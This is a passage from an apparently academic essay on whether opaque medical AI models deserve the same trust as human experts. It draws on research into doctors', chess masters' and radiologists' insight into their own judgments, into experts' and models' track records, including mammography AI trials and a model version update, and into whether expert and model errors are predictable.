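The shoppers and students in these experiments had no special training in what they were judging, and neither did most participants in choice-blindness experiments. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that professionals did somewhat better. In earlier studies, the factors that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they relied on almost always matched, at least partly, the factors that predicted their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people trained in rules for weighing evidence can recite those rules without observing their own thoughts.

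Researchers can find out what influences a doctor without asking. They present many imaginary patients, record the doctor's decision about each, and fit an equation to the decisions:

decision = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃

Each x stands for a cue, the psychologists' term for one piece of information about the patient, such as age or cholesterol level. Each b, or weight, is an estimate of how much that cue changes the decision when the other cues stay the same. The researchers then ask the doctor how much each cue counted and compare the answers with the weights.

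Jonathan Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), used this method with 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read about 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and rated how likely they were to prescribe a drug to lower it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the importance of the 13 cues from 0 to 10. The table compares how many doctors said that a cue made them more likely to prescribe with how many it influenced in that direction to a statistically significant degree:

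| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Decisions showed that it did (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but less reliable when they said they had used one. They gave diabetes and family history the same median importance rating, 7 out of 10, but on average diabetes had more than twice as much influence on their decisions.

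Part of the gap may come from the counting method used in the table. A small but real influence can fail to reach statistical significance in 130 cases, while a doctor who rated a cue only 1 out of 10 still counts as claiming to use it. But this can't explain why so many doctors thought family history was important and so few were measurably influenced by it. Jonathan Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew all these risk factors were relevant but found weighing them all at once too complex.

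*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries's 1995 doctoral thesis, extended this work to other decisions and found that only about four of the 12 or 13 cues influenced the average doctor. Harries tested and rejected two explanations that would be kinder to the doctors. The first was that they understood their own policies but couldn't state them. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty had found in 1989 that many students could pick out a description of their own policy from a set that included other people's. The second was that the equation was too simple to capture how doctors think.

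In another of Harries's experiments, doctors chose which facts about each patient to look at before deciding. The importance they claimed for each fact corresponded more closely to how often they looked at it than to how much it affected their decisions. So a doctor who always checks for a family history of heart disease may remember checking and assume the answer made a difference.

A doctor who mistakenly believes she has allowed for a patient's family history has no reason to go back and do it. Jonathan Evans and colleagues therefore recommended clear guidelines and tools for calculating risk. Most of the doctors they interviewed either had no guidelines for treating raised cholesterol or did not follow the ones they had.

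Although doctors describe their own policies poorly, an outsider can describe them quite well. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* reports that equations of this kind accounted for an average of 78 percent of the variation in Irish family doctors' ratings of back pain severity, and 71 percent in their ratings of future disability risk. The doctors gave more weight to current pain and mobility when rating severity, and more to the patient's motivation when rating future risk. Zerilli argued that a complicated model can have a short description that predicts its answers, and the same seems to be true of doctors. But that description comes from someone who has analysed their decisions, and may not match what the doctors would say themselves.

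### What people can report accurately

In the same period, other psychologists defended people's accounts of their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can reliably report information they paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory. The best method is to have them think aloud as they work. Reports become unreliable when researchers ask about something people never attended to, because people can then only guess. Questions about motives often prompt such guesses, as do general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?"

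Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between these two pairs of psychologists as typical of polarised views about introspection. The two pairs agree on more than that suggests. Ericsson and Simon accept the finding that people who look back on their motives identify them no better than observers do, and their theory explains why. It also suggests that the Plymouth doctors' task was particularly hard, because they had to sum up 130 decisions from memory. Thinking aloud about each patient might have produced better reports. In later experiments, however, even people who described their thoughts just after finishing a task forgot or made up a substantial amount.

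Ericsson and Simon also suggest a way to tell a good report from a guess. Someone who says only that she broke a problem into smaller steps may be inferring it. But if she immediately names the steps, and they fit other evidence about how she solved the problem, it is hard to see how she could have named them without remembering them.

This theory implies that a beginner may be able to explain a judgment better than an expert who is right much more often. Once practice has made a judgment automatic, in the way Peters describes, the expert notices fewer of its intermediate steps.

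### Chess masters

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, first published in Dutch in 1946, he reported that grandmasters did not consider many more moves than strong amateurs or look much further ahead. The grandmasters chose better moves largely because they considered better ones. They could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, while ordinary club players remembered only about half the pieces.

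In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well a master, a good club player and a beginner remembered chess positions. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master could correctly place about 16 pieces and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others, though later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise thousands of familiar groups of pieces, which bring good moves to mind.

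If this is right, thinking aloud captures only part of a master's skill. A master can report the moves she considered and the replies she expected, because she attended to them one by one, but not the recognition that suggested those moves, because she was aware only of its result.

Chess players can also be mistaken about their own deliberate search for a move. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous five-move pattern and a less familiar three-move solution. Players who had found the famous solution said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers altered the position to rule out the famous solution, players could find the shorter one.

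The players were probably sincere. They were trying to find something better and didn't realize that their attention had stayed on the same part of the board. An observer who had only their spoken report would have concluded that they had searched the rest of the board and found nothing.

### Radiologists

Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can say almost nothing about what caused their judgment. Karla Evans and colleagues tested a total of 49 radiologists in four experiments to find out what in the images they were responding to. They measured performance with the statistic d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling normal from abnormal images. When radiologists saw one breast at a time, d′ was 1.16 for breasts with an abnormality and 0.59 for the healthy breast of a woman with an abnormality in the other. A radiologist who leans towards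 neither answer would be right about 72 and 62 percent of the time, respectively.

The researchers tested several cues that the radiologists might have been using. Radiologists normally compare the two breasts, but they still beat chance when the images came from two different women. Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor, but how dense a breast looked was almost unrelated to how abnormal the radiologists thought it was. Removing fine detail lowered d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing coarse shapes lowered it only to 0.79. The radiologists also did slightly better than chance when shown a square of tissue, about an eighth of a breast, that contained no visible abnormality.

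When the radiologists could see both breasts, they marked the correct area 21 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for random marks. They did no better when they were more confident that something was wrong.

Experts may sometimes have no visible feature to point to as the reason for a judgment. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms of women who later developed the disease, including some with no visible signs of cancer. They report that the radiologists could detect abnormality even before such signs appeared. Looking for longer does not seem to help, since Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, found that radiologists performed similarly whether they saw the images for half a second or for as long as they wanted.

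*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that radiologists probably form two kinds of first impression. One comes from a particular spot and can guide the eyes to it, while the other comes from the texture of the whole image. This might explain why some experiments, unlike those by Karla Evans and colleagues, found that radiologists could locate abnormalities after a glimpse.

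First impressions also vary from one occasion to the next. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists, who rated the same images twice after seeing each for half a second. Only 13 scored at least 0.6 for consistency, which the paper describes as the minimum standard, and only three exceeded 0.7. Agreement between different radiologists was even lower, at 0.31. If a radiologist would have judged the same image differently on another day, part of the cause lies outside the image, so no description of the image could fully explain her judgment.

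Researchers can partly reconstruct how radiologists make judgments they can't explain. According to *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, measurements of a whole mammogram can predict a radiologist's first impression of it. But a feature that predicts the impression may not have caused it, and LIME's explanations of a model have the same limitation.

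In normal reading, however, experts reach a d′ of roughly 2.5 to 3, compared with about 1 after half a second. Most of their accuracy therefore depends on longer examination, during which they usually find something they can show to a colleague.

### A skill that turned out to be teachable

Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks within a day of hatching, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with more than 98 percent accuracy. The skill was thought to take years of practice, and philosophers often cite it as an example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

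Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar questioned this in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). They showed novices 18 photographs of chicks' genital areas, including some rare and difficult ones. The novices identified the sex correctly about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. The novices then read a short instruction explaining where to find a small structure and how to tell the sex by whether it was bulging or flat. When they judged the same photographs again, they were right 84 percent of the time, about as often as professionals.

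This undermines the inference that if experts can't easily say how they do a task, nobody can. Someone may be able to find a usable rule by studying the task, even if practitioners never needed to state one. The result doesn't show that a novice could do the job in a hatchery, where professionals handle live birds and need to expose the right area in a fraction of a second. The novices saw photographs in which that area was already exposed. The result also doesn't prove that every professional relies on the feature in the instruction. Nobody has yet found a similarly short instruction for the texture that radiologists detect in a glimpse.

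### Degrees of opacity

Experts can explain most of their judgments only in part. A radiologist may first feel that an image looks bad and then search it until she finds a lesion. The lesion did not cause the feeling, but she can mark it for a second radiologist to examine. A chess master may not know why she thought of sacrificing a knight, but she can give the moves that follow, and an opponent can check them for flaws. In both cases, the expert gives reasons to accept her conclusion without explaining how she first reached it.

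The family doctors' reasons are harder to check. A colleague can confirm that a patient has diabetes and that diabetes increases the risk of heart disease, but can't tell from one case whether the diabetes affected the prescription. Someone also has to compare many of the doctor's decisions to discover that she ignored another risk factor she believes she considered.

The claim that experts can't explain their judgments is therefore too strong. They can often report what they looked at, considered and expect to happen, and much of this is accurate. But the evidence indicates that experts often can't tell which features of a case produced their judgment or how much each one mattered, and that they may not realise this. This evidence is strongest for first impressions and for judgments that combine many cues.

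That is enough for the first premise of the parity argument if people are right to rely on some of these judgments. Nobody relies on a half-second glimpse alone, and hospitals use nurses' worry scores mainly to decide which patients need a closer look. Patients do, however, take prescribed drugs without anyone checking how the doctor weighed the cues. But the Plymouth doctors' agreement about which patients to treat was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, so they can't all have been right.

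Defenders of parity should also compare similar outputs from experts and models. If a model gives only a probability of cancer, its output is closer to a radiologist's first impression than to her full report, which describes where the lesion is and what it looks like. Even if neither the radiologist nor the model can report the true causes of a judgment, the full report gives other doctors more to check.

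A better study could show how much experts know about their own judgments. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson proposed the essential control, which is to compare experts' reports of how they weighed the evidence with what they said beforehand, what they learned in training, and what they believe their colleagues do. Researchers could apply this to radiologists reading mammograms at their normal pace. They would digitally alter one feature at a time, such as a lesion or the surrounding texture, and show each radiologist the original and altered images several times, weeks apart, to separate the effect of the change from day-to-day variation. After every reading, the radiologist would say what had influenced her, and another radiologist would look at the same image and guess what had influenced the first.

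A radiologist would have real insight into her own judgment if her reports predicted the effects of the changes better than both her colleague's guesses and her own earlier statements did. Otherwise, she would only be giving the reasons that any radiologist might give. Existing evidence suggests that her reports would be accurate about lesions she had noticed, though a colleague might guess those just as well. It also suggests that her reports would be of little use for identifying the texture that shaped her first impression.

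## Whether trust in experts rests on track records

The family doctors in Plymouth also had real patients, who took the prescribed drugs without knowing how often their doctor was right. According to the parity argument, a good track record justifies this kind of trust. If most experts have no record, the argument needs a different justification or a much narrower conclusion.

### Scored games and unscored diagnoses

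Of the experts in this debate, chess players have the best records. Tournament organisers use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts how many points a player will score against a given opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A chess player rated 200 points above her opponent should average about 0.76 points per game. Her rating rises if she scores more than that and falls if she scores less. The rating reflects everything she does at the board, including calculation, so it isn't a record of her intuition alone.

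Doctors seldom get such clear results. A patient who recovers may have had the illness the doctor diagnosed, or a different one that cleared up by itself. A patient who doesn't recover may go to another doctor, and the first may never hear about it. Gordon Schiff's *Minimizing Diagnostic Error* (2008) compares much of diagnosis to an open-loop system, one that acts without measuring the results. New York State has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s, but most patients who choose a doctor have only credentials to go by, such as a licence or a hospital post. Credentials are indirect evidence of accuracy, because medical examinations include cases with known answers, but they don't show what share of a doctor's diagnoses are correct twenty years later.

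A defender of parity can reply that a track record can justify patients' trust even if they don't know about it, just as airline passengers rarely know the accident rate. But someone does know the accident rate, whereas nobody knows the error rate for many kinds of diagnosis. A doctor may still be reliable even if nobody has measured it, but then people need another way to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones.

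### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what will happen, whether or not the expert can name them. The expert must also have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

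By this test, a fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse deserves more trust than a trader's feeling about a share price. A burning building probably gives some warning, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

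Chess easily meets both conditions. The rules don't change, and a bad move usually costs a player the game within hours.

Hospital nurses meet the conditions less fully. Patients often show early signs of deterioration, and a nurse may soon find out whether she was right to worry. But if she calls for help and the patient stays well, she can't tell whether the help worked or the worry was unfounded. Kahneman and Klein describe a clearer case, in which nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Nurses in that position can learn from the test results whether they were right. These nurses could not at first say how they knew, but they identified a range of cues when researchers asked them about specific incidents. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

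Radiologists have a better chance of learning to avoid false alarms than of learning what they overlook, because they get uneven feedback. If a radiologist recalls a woman after a screening mammogram, further tests soon establish whether she has cancer. A missed cancer may take a year or two to come to light, perhaps at another hospital, and the radiologist will hear of it only if someone traces the earlier image back to them.

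Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, but they stress that professionals can be skilled at one task and poor at another. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that has one list of professions in which experienced people perform well and another of professions in which they perform poorly. Nurses and physicians are on both lists, while chess masters are only on the first and court judges only on the second. Judges have a problem with feedback, because a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have offended if released.

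Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The same two questions apply to a model. During training, a model gets immediate feedback on every labelled example, which is more than any radiologist gets. But it learns the wrong lesson if the recorded outcomes are misleading, as they were for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Kahneman and Klein therefore think an algorithm needs a reliable measure of the right answer, a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. They also want people to keep monitoring the algorithm.

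### When researchers keep score

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published an analysis of 136 such studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies and experts in 8, and the other 65 found no difference.

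A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg helps explain why experts are less accurate than equations. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments, much as researchers later did with the family doctors in Plymouth. On new patients, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Because an equation derived from a clinician's own judgments contains no extra medical knowledge, Kahneman and Klein conclude that it is more accurate because it is consistent. The clinician applies much the same policy but gives different answers on different occasions.

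These findings weaken the case for trusting experts, but they give little support to trusting opaque models. A clinician could work out most of these formulas with pencil and paper, so a critic can cite the results as a reason to replace hunches with transparent rules. Kahneman and Klein also deny that the studies show that experts are incompetent. Most of the tasks had only weak and uncertain cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies did not find that clinicians missed strong cues that a formula had detected.

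### One radiologist's record

Mammography should be a good place to look for individual track records, because screening programmes eventually find out which women had cancer. Craig Beam, Peter Layde and Daniel Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the Interpretation of Screening Mammograms by US Radiologists*, had 108 radiologists read the same 79 mammograms. The share of cancers they caught (their sensitivity) varied by at least 40 percentage points. Part of this variation came from differences in caution, because a radiologist who recalls more women will catch more cancers and also raise more false alarms. A measure of skill that allows for caution varied by as much as 11 points. The average for the profession may therefore be a poor guide to the skill of the radiologist who reads a particular woman's mammogram.

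Daily work reveals surprisingly little about how good one radiologist is. Suppose she reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year and 5 women in every 1,000 have cancer. She will see 25 cancers. If she finds 20, her measured sensitivity is 80 percent, but luck strongly affects such a small sample. A confidence interval shows how much. If p is the share of cancers found and n the number of cancers, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, has these limits:

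(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. The table compares the radiologist with a model that finds 800 of 1,000 cancers in an archive of old mammograms:

| Record | Cancers | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, one year | 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| Radiologist, five years | 125 | 100 | 72% to 86% |
| Model, one test | 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

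The radiologist would need 40 years to see as many cancers as the model saw in its test. Annual figures can also rank colleagues in the wrong order. If one radiologist finds 85 percent of cancers over the long run and another finds 75 percent, and each sees 25 cancers a year, the weaker one will match or outperform the stronger one in about one year out of four.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because 4,975 of the 5,000 women do not have cancer. The model's narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the women in the archive and those the model will screen.

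Special tests can make up for the shortage of cancers in ordinary screening. People who read screening mammograms in Britain regularly take one called PERFORMS, which contains far more. In *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, Yan Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model two test sets that 552 readers had already taken, which included 70 breasts with cancer. The model caught 84 percent of the cancers and the readers caught an average of 90 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model correctly cleared 89 percent of the other breasts, compared with 76 percent for the readers. The parity argument needs direct comparisons like this one, although people may read more cautiously in a test than at work. The averages also don't show whether the model and the readers missed the same cancers.

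Whole screening programmes have firmer track records than individual radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites 2011 to 2016 data from the German programme, which detected about 70 to 72 percent of cancers even though two readers looked at each mammogram. This figure may be more relevant than an individual radiologist's record to a woman deciding whether to attend, because she relies on the whole service.

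### Two comparisons from 2026

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, AI software rated the images first, and its rating determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

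Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. The share caught can rise merely because screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm, so the investigators' main measure was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years. With AI there were 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it. Chance could explain this difference, but the investigators could rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, an increase of 20 percent, the limit they had set.

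The trial is strong evidence for a screening service in which radiologists use an opaque model. It can't show that the model deserves as much trust as a radiologist, because no group relied on the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that such past success can be evidence that a human-AI team is a reliable process. They focus on teams that outperform both the human and the AI working separately, and showing this would require testing the AI by itself. They also warn that a good average can hide poor results for some groups of people. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity improved consistently across ages and breast densities, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

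Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* comparing doctors with an AI system. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, like a panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), doctors scored 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 percent without them. On cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

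The study scored doctors on cases with known answers, which is rarely done. But the doctors were generalists working alone, and hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Scores on published puzzles may also be a poor guide to performance with ordinary patients, which makes the emergency cases more informative. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, to study the system with real patients.

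The track record also applies to a particular combination of software. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, and that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital using the system with a different model could not assume it would get the same results.

### How an update can end a record

The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product. Version 2.1, which has a different architecture and was trained on more data, became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published their results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Each version scored every examination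 from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer.

The new version was better on average. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 45.0 percent before and 44.5 percent after. But these averages conceal many changes in individual cases:

| Which version gave a score of 10 | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
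|---|---|---|
| Both | 631 | 66 |
| Only the old version | 11 | 24 |
| Only the new version | 58 | 23 |
| Neither | 37 | 87 |

In the Swedish trial, two radiologists read the images that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Under that rule, the update would have given 81 of these women with cancer a second reader and taken one away from 35 others. Three of the 11 screen-detected cancers whose scores fell had looked suspicious to both radiologists who originally read the images. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that an updated version would lower the score of any cancer found at screening, and they found no obvious explanation for the higher scores either.

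The old record keeps some value because the new version gives similar answers in most cases. But the trial measured how radiologists performed with version 1.7, and that result doesn't automatically apply to version 2.1. Tests on archives can quickly replace part of the lost record. They can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and Larsen and colleagues say the effect on false alarms remains unknown.

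An update can also mislead people who have learned how a system behaves. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes users who know when to trust a system and where it is weak, and who keep relying on that knowledge after the system changes. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Smaller updates can still change how a user should interpret the output. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for notifying users of changes, because a notice about every update would overwhelm them.

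Radiologists also change as they gain experience, get new equipment and grow older, and nobody retests them each time. Their track records can therefore go out of date too, but one radiologist's decline doesn't affect every hospital at once, the way a faulty model update might.

### If experts have no records

The shortage of track records strengthens the objection that something else justifies trust in experts, such as their training or accountability. But critics have to show that these things justify it. Training and licences are not enough by themselves, since trained clinical psychologists often did worse than simple formulas. To show that licensing selects accurate doctors, someone would have to measure licensed doctors' accuracy, which would amount to a track record for the profession. Accountability gives people some reasons for trust that don't depend on accuracy, such as the prospect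 of compensation, but researchers would have to measure whether it also makes doctors more accurate. If nothing justifies trusting unmeasured doctors, that trust can't serve as a standard that models fail to meet.

Defenders of parity have a similar problem, because they can't claim that a model is as accurate as a doctor if nobody knows how accurate the doctor is. They could claim only that equal records deserve equal trust where both sides have them. That would cover mammography screening and perhaps the nurses whose worry scores Romero-Brufau and colleagues checked, but little of a family doctor's daily work. Alternatively, they could argue that a tested model deserves more trust than an untested doctor. This is plausible if the test involved the same task, similar patients and the version of the model now in use. Otherwise the model has no relevant record either, and a doctor with years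 of practice and good feedback may be the safer choice.

Most of the track records experts have are for groups rather than individuals. The worry scores came from many nurses at one hospital, so a doctor who acts on one nurse's worry must assume she is about as accurate as her colleagues. Beam and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be risky, even though people share much of their cognition. A model's record can apply more directly. If hospitals install the same version in the same way, each copy should give the same answer to the same image, so the record describes the system a patient will encounter, at least until the next update.

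## Whose mistakes are easier to foresee

Two judges with the same track record can fail on different cases. If a radiologist misses mainly faint tumours in dense tissue, her hospital can ask a colleague to read those images too. If a model misses just as many tumours but nobody can tell which ones it will miss, the hospital doesn't know which images need a second reader. Hill calls human opacity "stable and uniform" and that of AI "unstable and diverse", which suggests that experts' mistakes are usually predictable in this way and models' mistakes aren't. Hill offers no measurements, but other researchers have made some.

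A mistake is easier to guard against if it occurs in a case that looks hard, or if the judge (the expert or model) shows signs of doubt or performs equally well in new settings. It also does less harm if a second judge would catch it. These properties need not occur together, so experts may do better on some and models on others.

### Do errors fall on cases that look hard?

Accurate judges agree on most cases simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a measure called error consistency. It captures how far two judges succeed and fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracy alone predicts. If the judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

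expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of cases. If they agree in this way on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the judges' mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases.

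Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. A network designed to imitate the primate visual system had no higher κ with people, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71.

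These results support only half of Hill's claim. The networks' mistakes were unlike people's, so a person would have struggled to guess which pictures the networks would get wrong. But the networks were less diverse than people, making more similar mistakes even when their architectures differed considerably.

Some newer models make mistakes more like people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, and four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the error consistency between people. The other 30 typically reached about three quarters of that level. A model that resembled people on one task often did not on another, so human-like errors on silhouettes are a poor guide to how a model will fail on X-rays.

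Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other on pictures that had been blurred, faded or otherwise distorted, but they tested older kinds of model than the best ones in Athreya and Malladi's study. The measure also becomes less informative as models improve. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must fall towards zero as its accuracy approaches 100 percent, so a low κ for a highly accurate model may mean only that it rarely fails where people do.

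All these experiments used everyday objects and people with no special training. In mammography, experts' mistakes are sometimes more surprising than a model's. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers where a commercial model and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 cancers that the model missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, while the 11 that radiologists missed had a median size of 21. The sample is small, and it leaves out cancers that everyone missed, which were probably the hardest. Still, the model's misses look closer to what a radiologist would expect than the radiologists' own.

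Radiologists also miss cancers that look obvious later. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, re-examined the earlier screening images, each originally read by two radiologists, for 46 cancers found between screening rounds. Three experienced radiologists judged that eight of the cancers had been obvious on those images, and an AI model marked the right place in five of the eight. The reviewers knew where each cancer was, which makes a tumour much easier to see, so the eight may have been less obvious to the original readers.

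Models make strange mistakes too. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a model that gave low scores to seven cancers. Six were spiculated masses, whose radiating spikes are a classic sign of cancer, but all six were in dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see. False alarms can be stranger. In *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, the chatbot missed 3 of 61 cancers, while the radiologists missed 11. But it raised false alarms on 35 of the 39 cases without cancer, compared with the radiologists' 17, and many of the chatbot's were for harmless structures or artefacts near the edge of the image. A radiologist who checked only the images she found difficult would not have known to expect these false alarms.

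### What experts overlook

The best-known demonstration of a surprising expert error is *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in CT scans of the lungs. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, those twenty spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

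Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People concentrating on one task often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment that used real abnormalities instead of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would notice them.

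Hults and colleagues warn that many such studies cannot show that inattention caused the error. For example, a radiologist who finds one problem may stop searching, or may look less carefully for other diseases and still miss one. Although the cause makes no difference to the patient, it affects the remedy. Tests of attention seem to predict who will miss a second target they are looking for, but not who will notice something unexpected. Hospitals therefore can't prevent inattentional blindness by hiring more attentive radiologists. Having someone with a different task look at the same scan would probably help more.

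After decades of such experiments, psychologists can predict this type of mistake quite well. Patients probably can't, because they assume that a radiologist who studies their chest will notice a large tumour. A model designed only to detect lung nodules would not report a breast mass either, but a hospital can learn that from the model's stated purpose. The radiologists still have an advantage, since 17 of the 50 reported the mass without being asked to look for it.

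### Disagreement and doubt

Experts who see the same case twice sometimes reach different conclusions, so their judgment seems less stable than Hill suggests. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation* (Hani Abujudeh and colleagues, 2010), three experienced radiologists reread 60 scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They disagreed in some major respect with 26 percent of their colleagues' reports and 32 percent of their own. With only 60 scans, the difference between those figures means little, but both are high.

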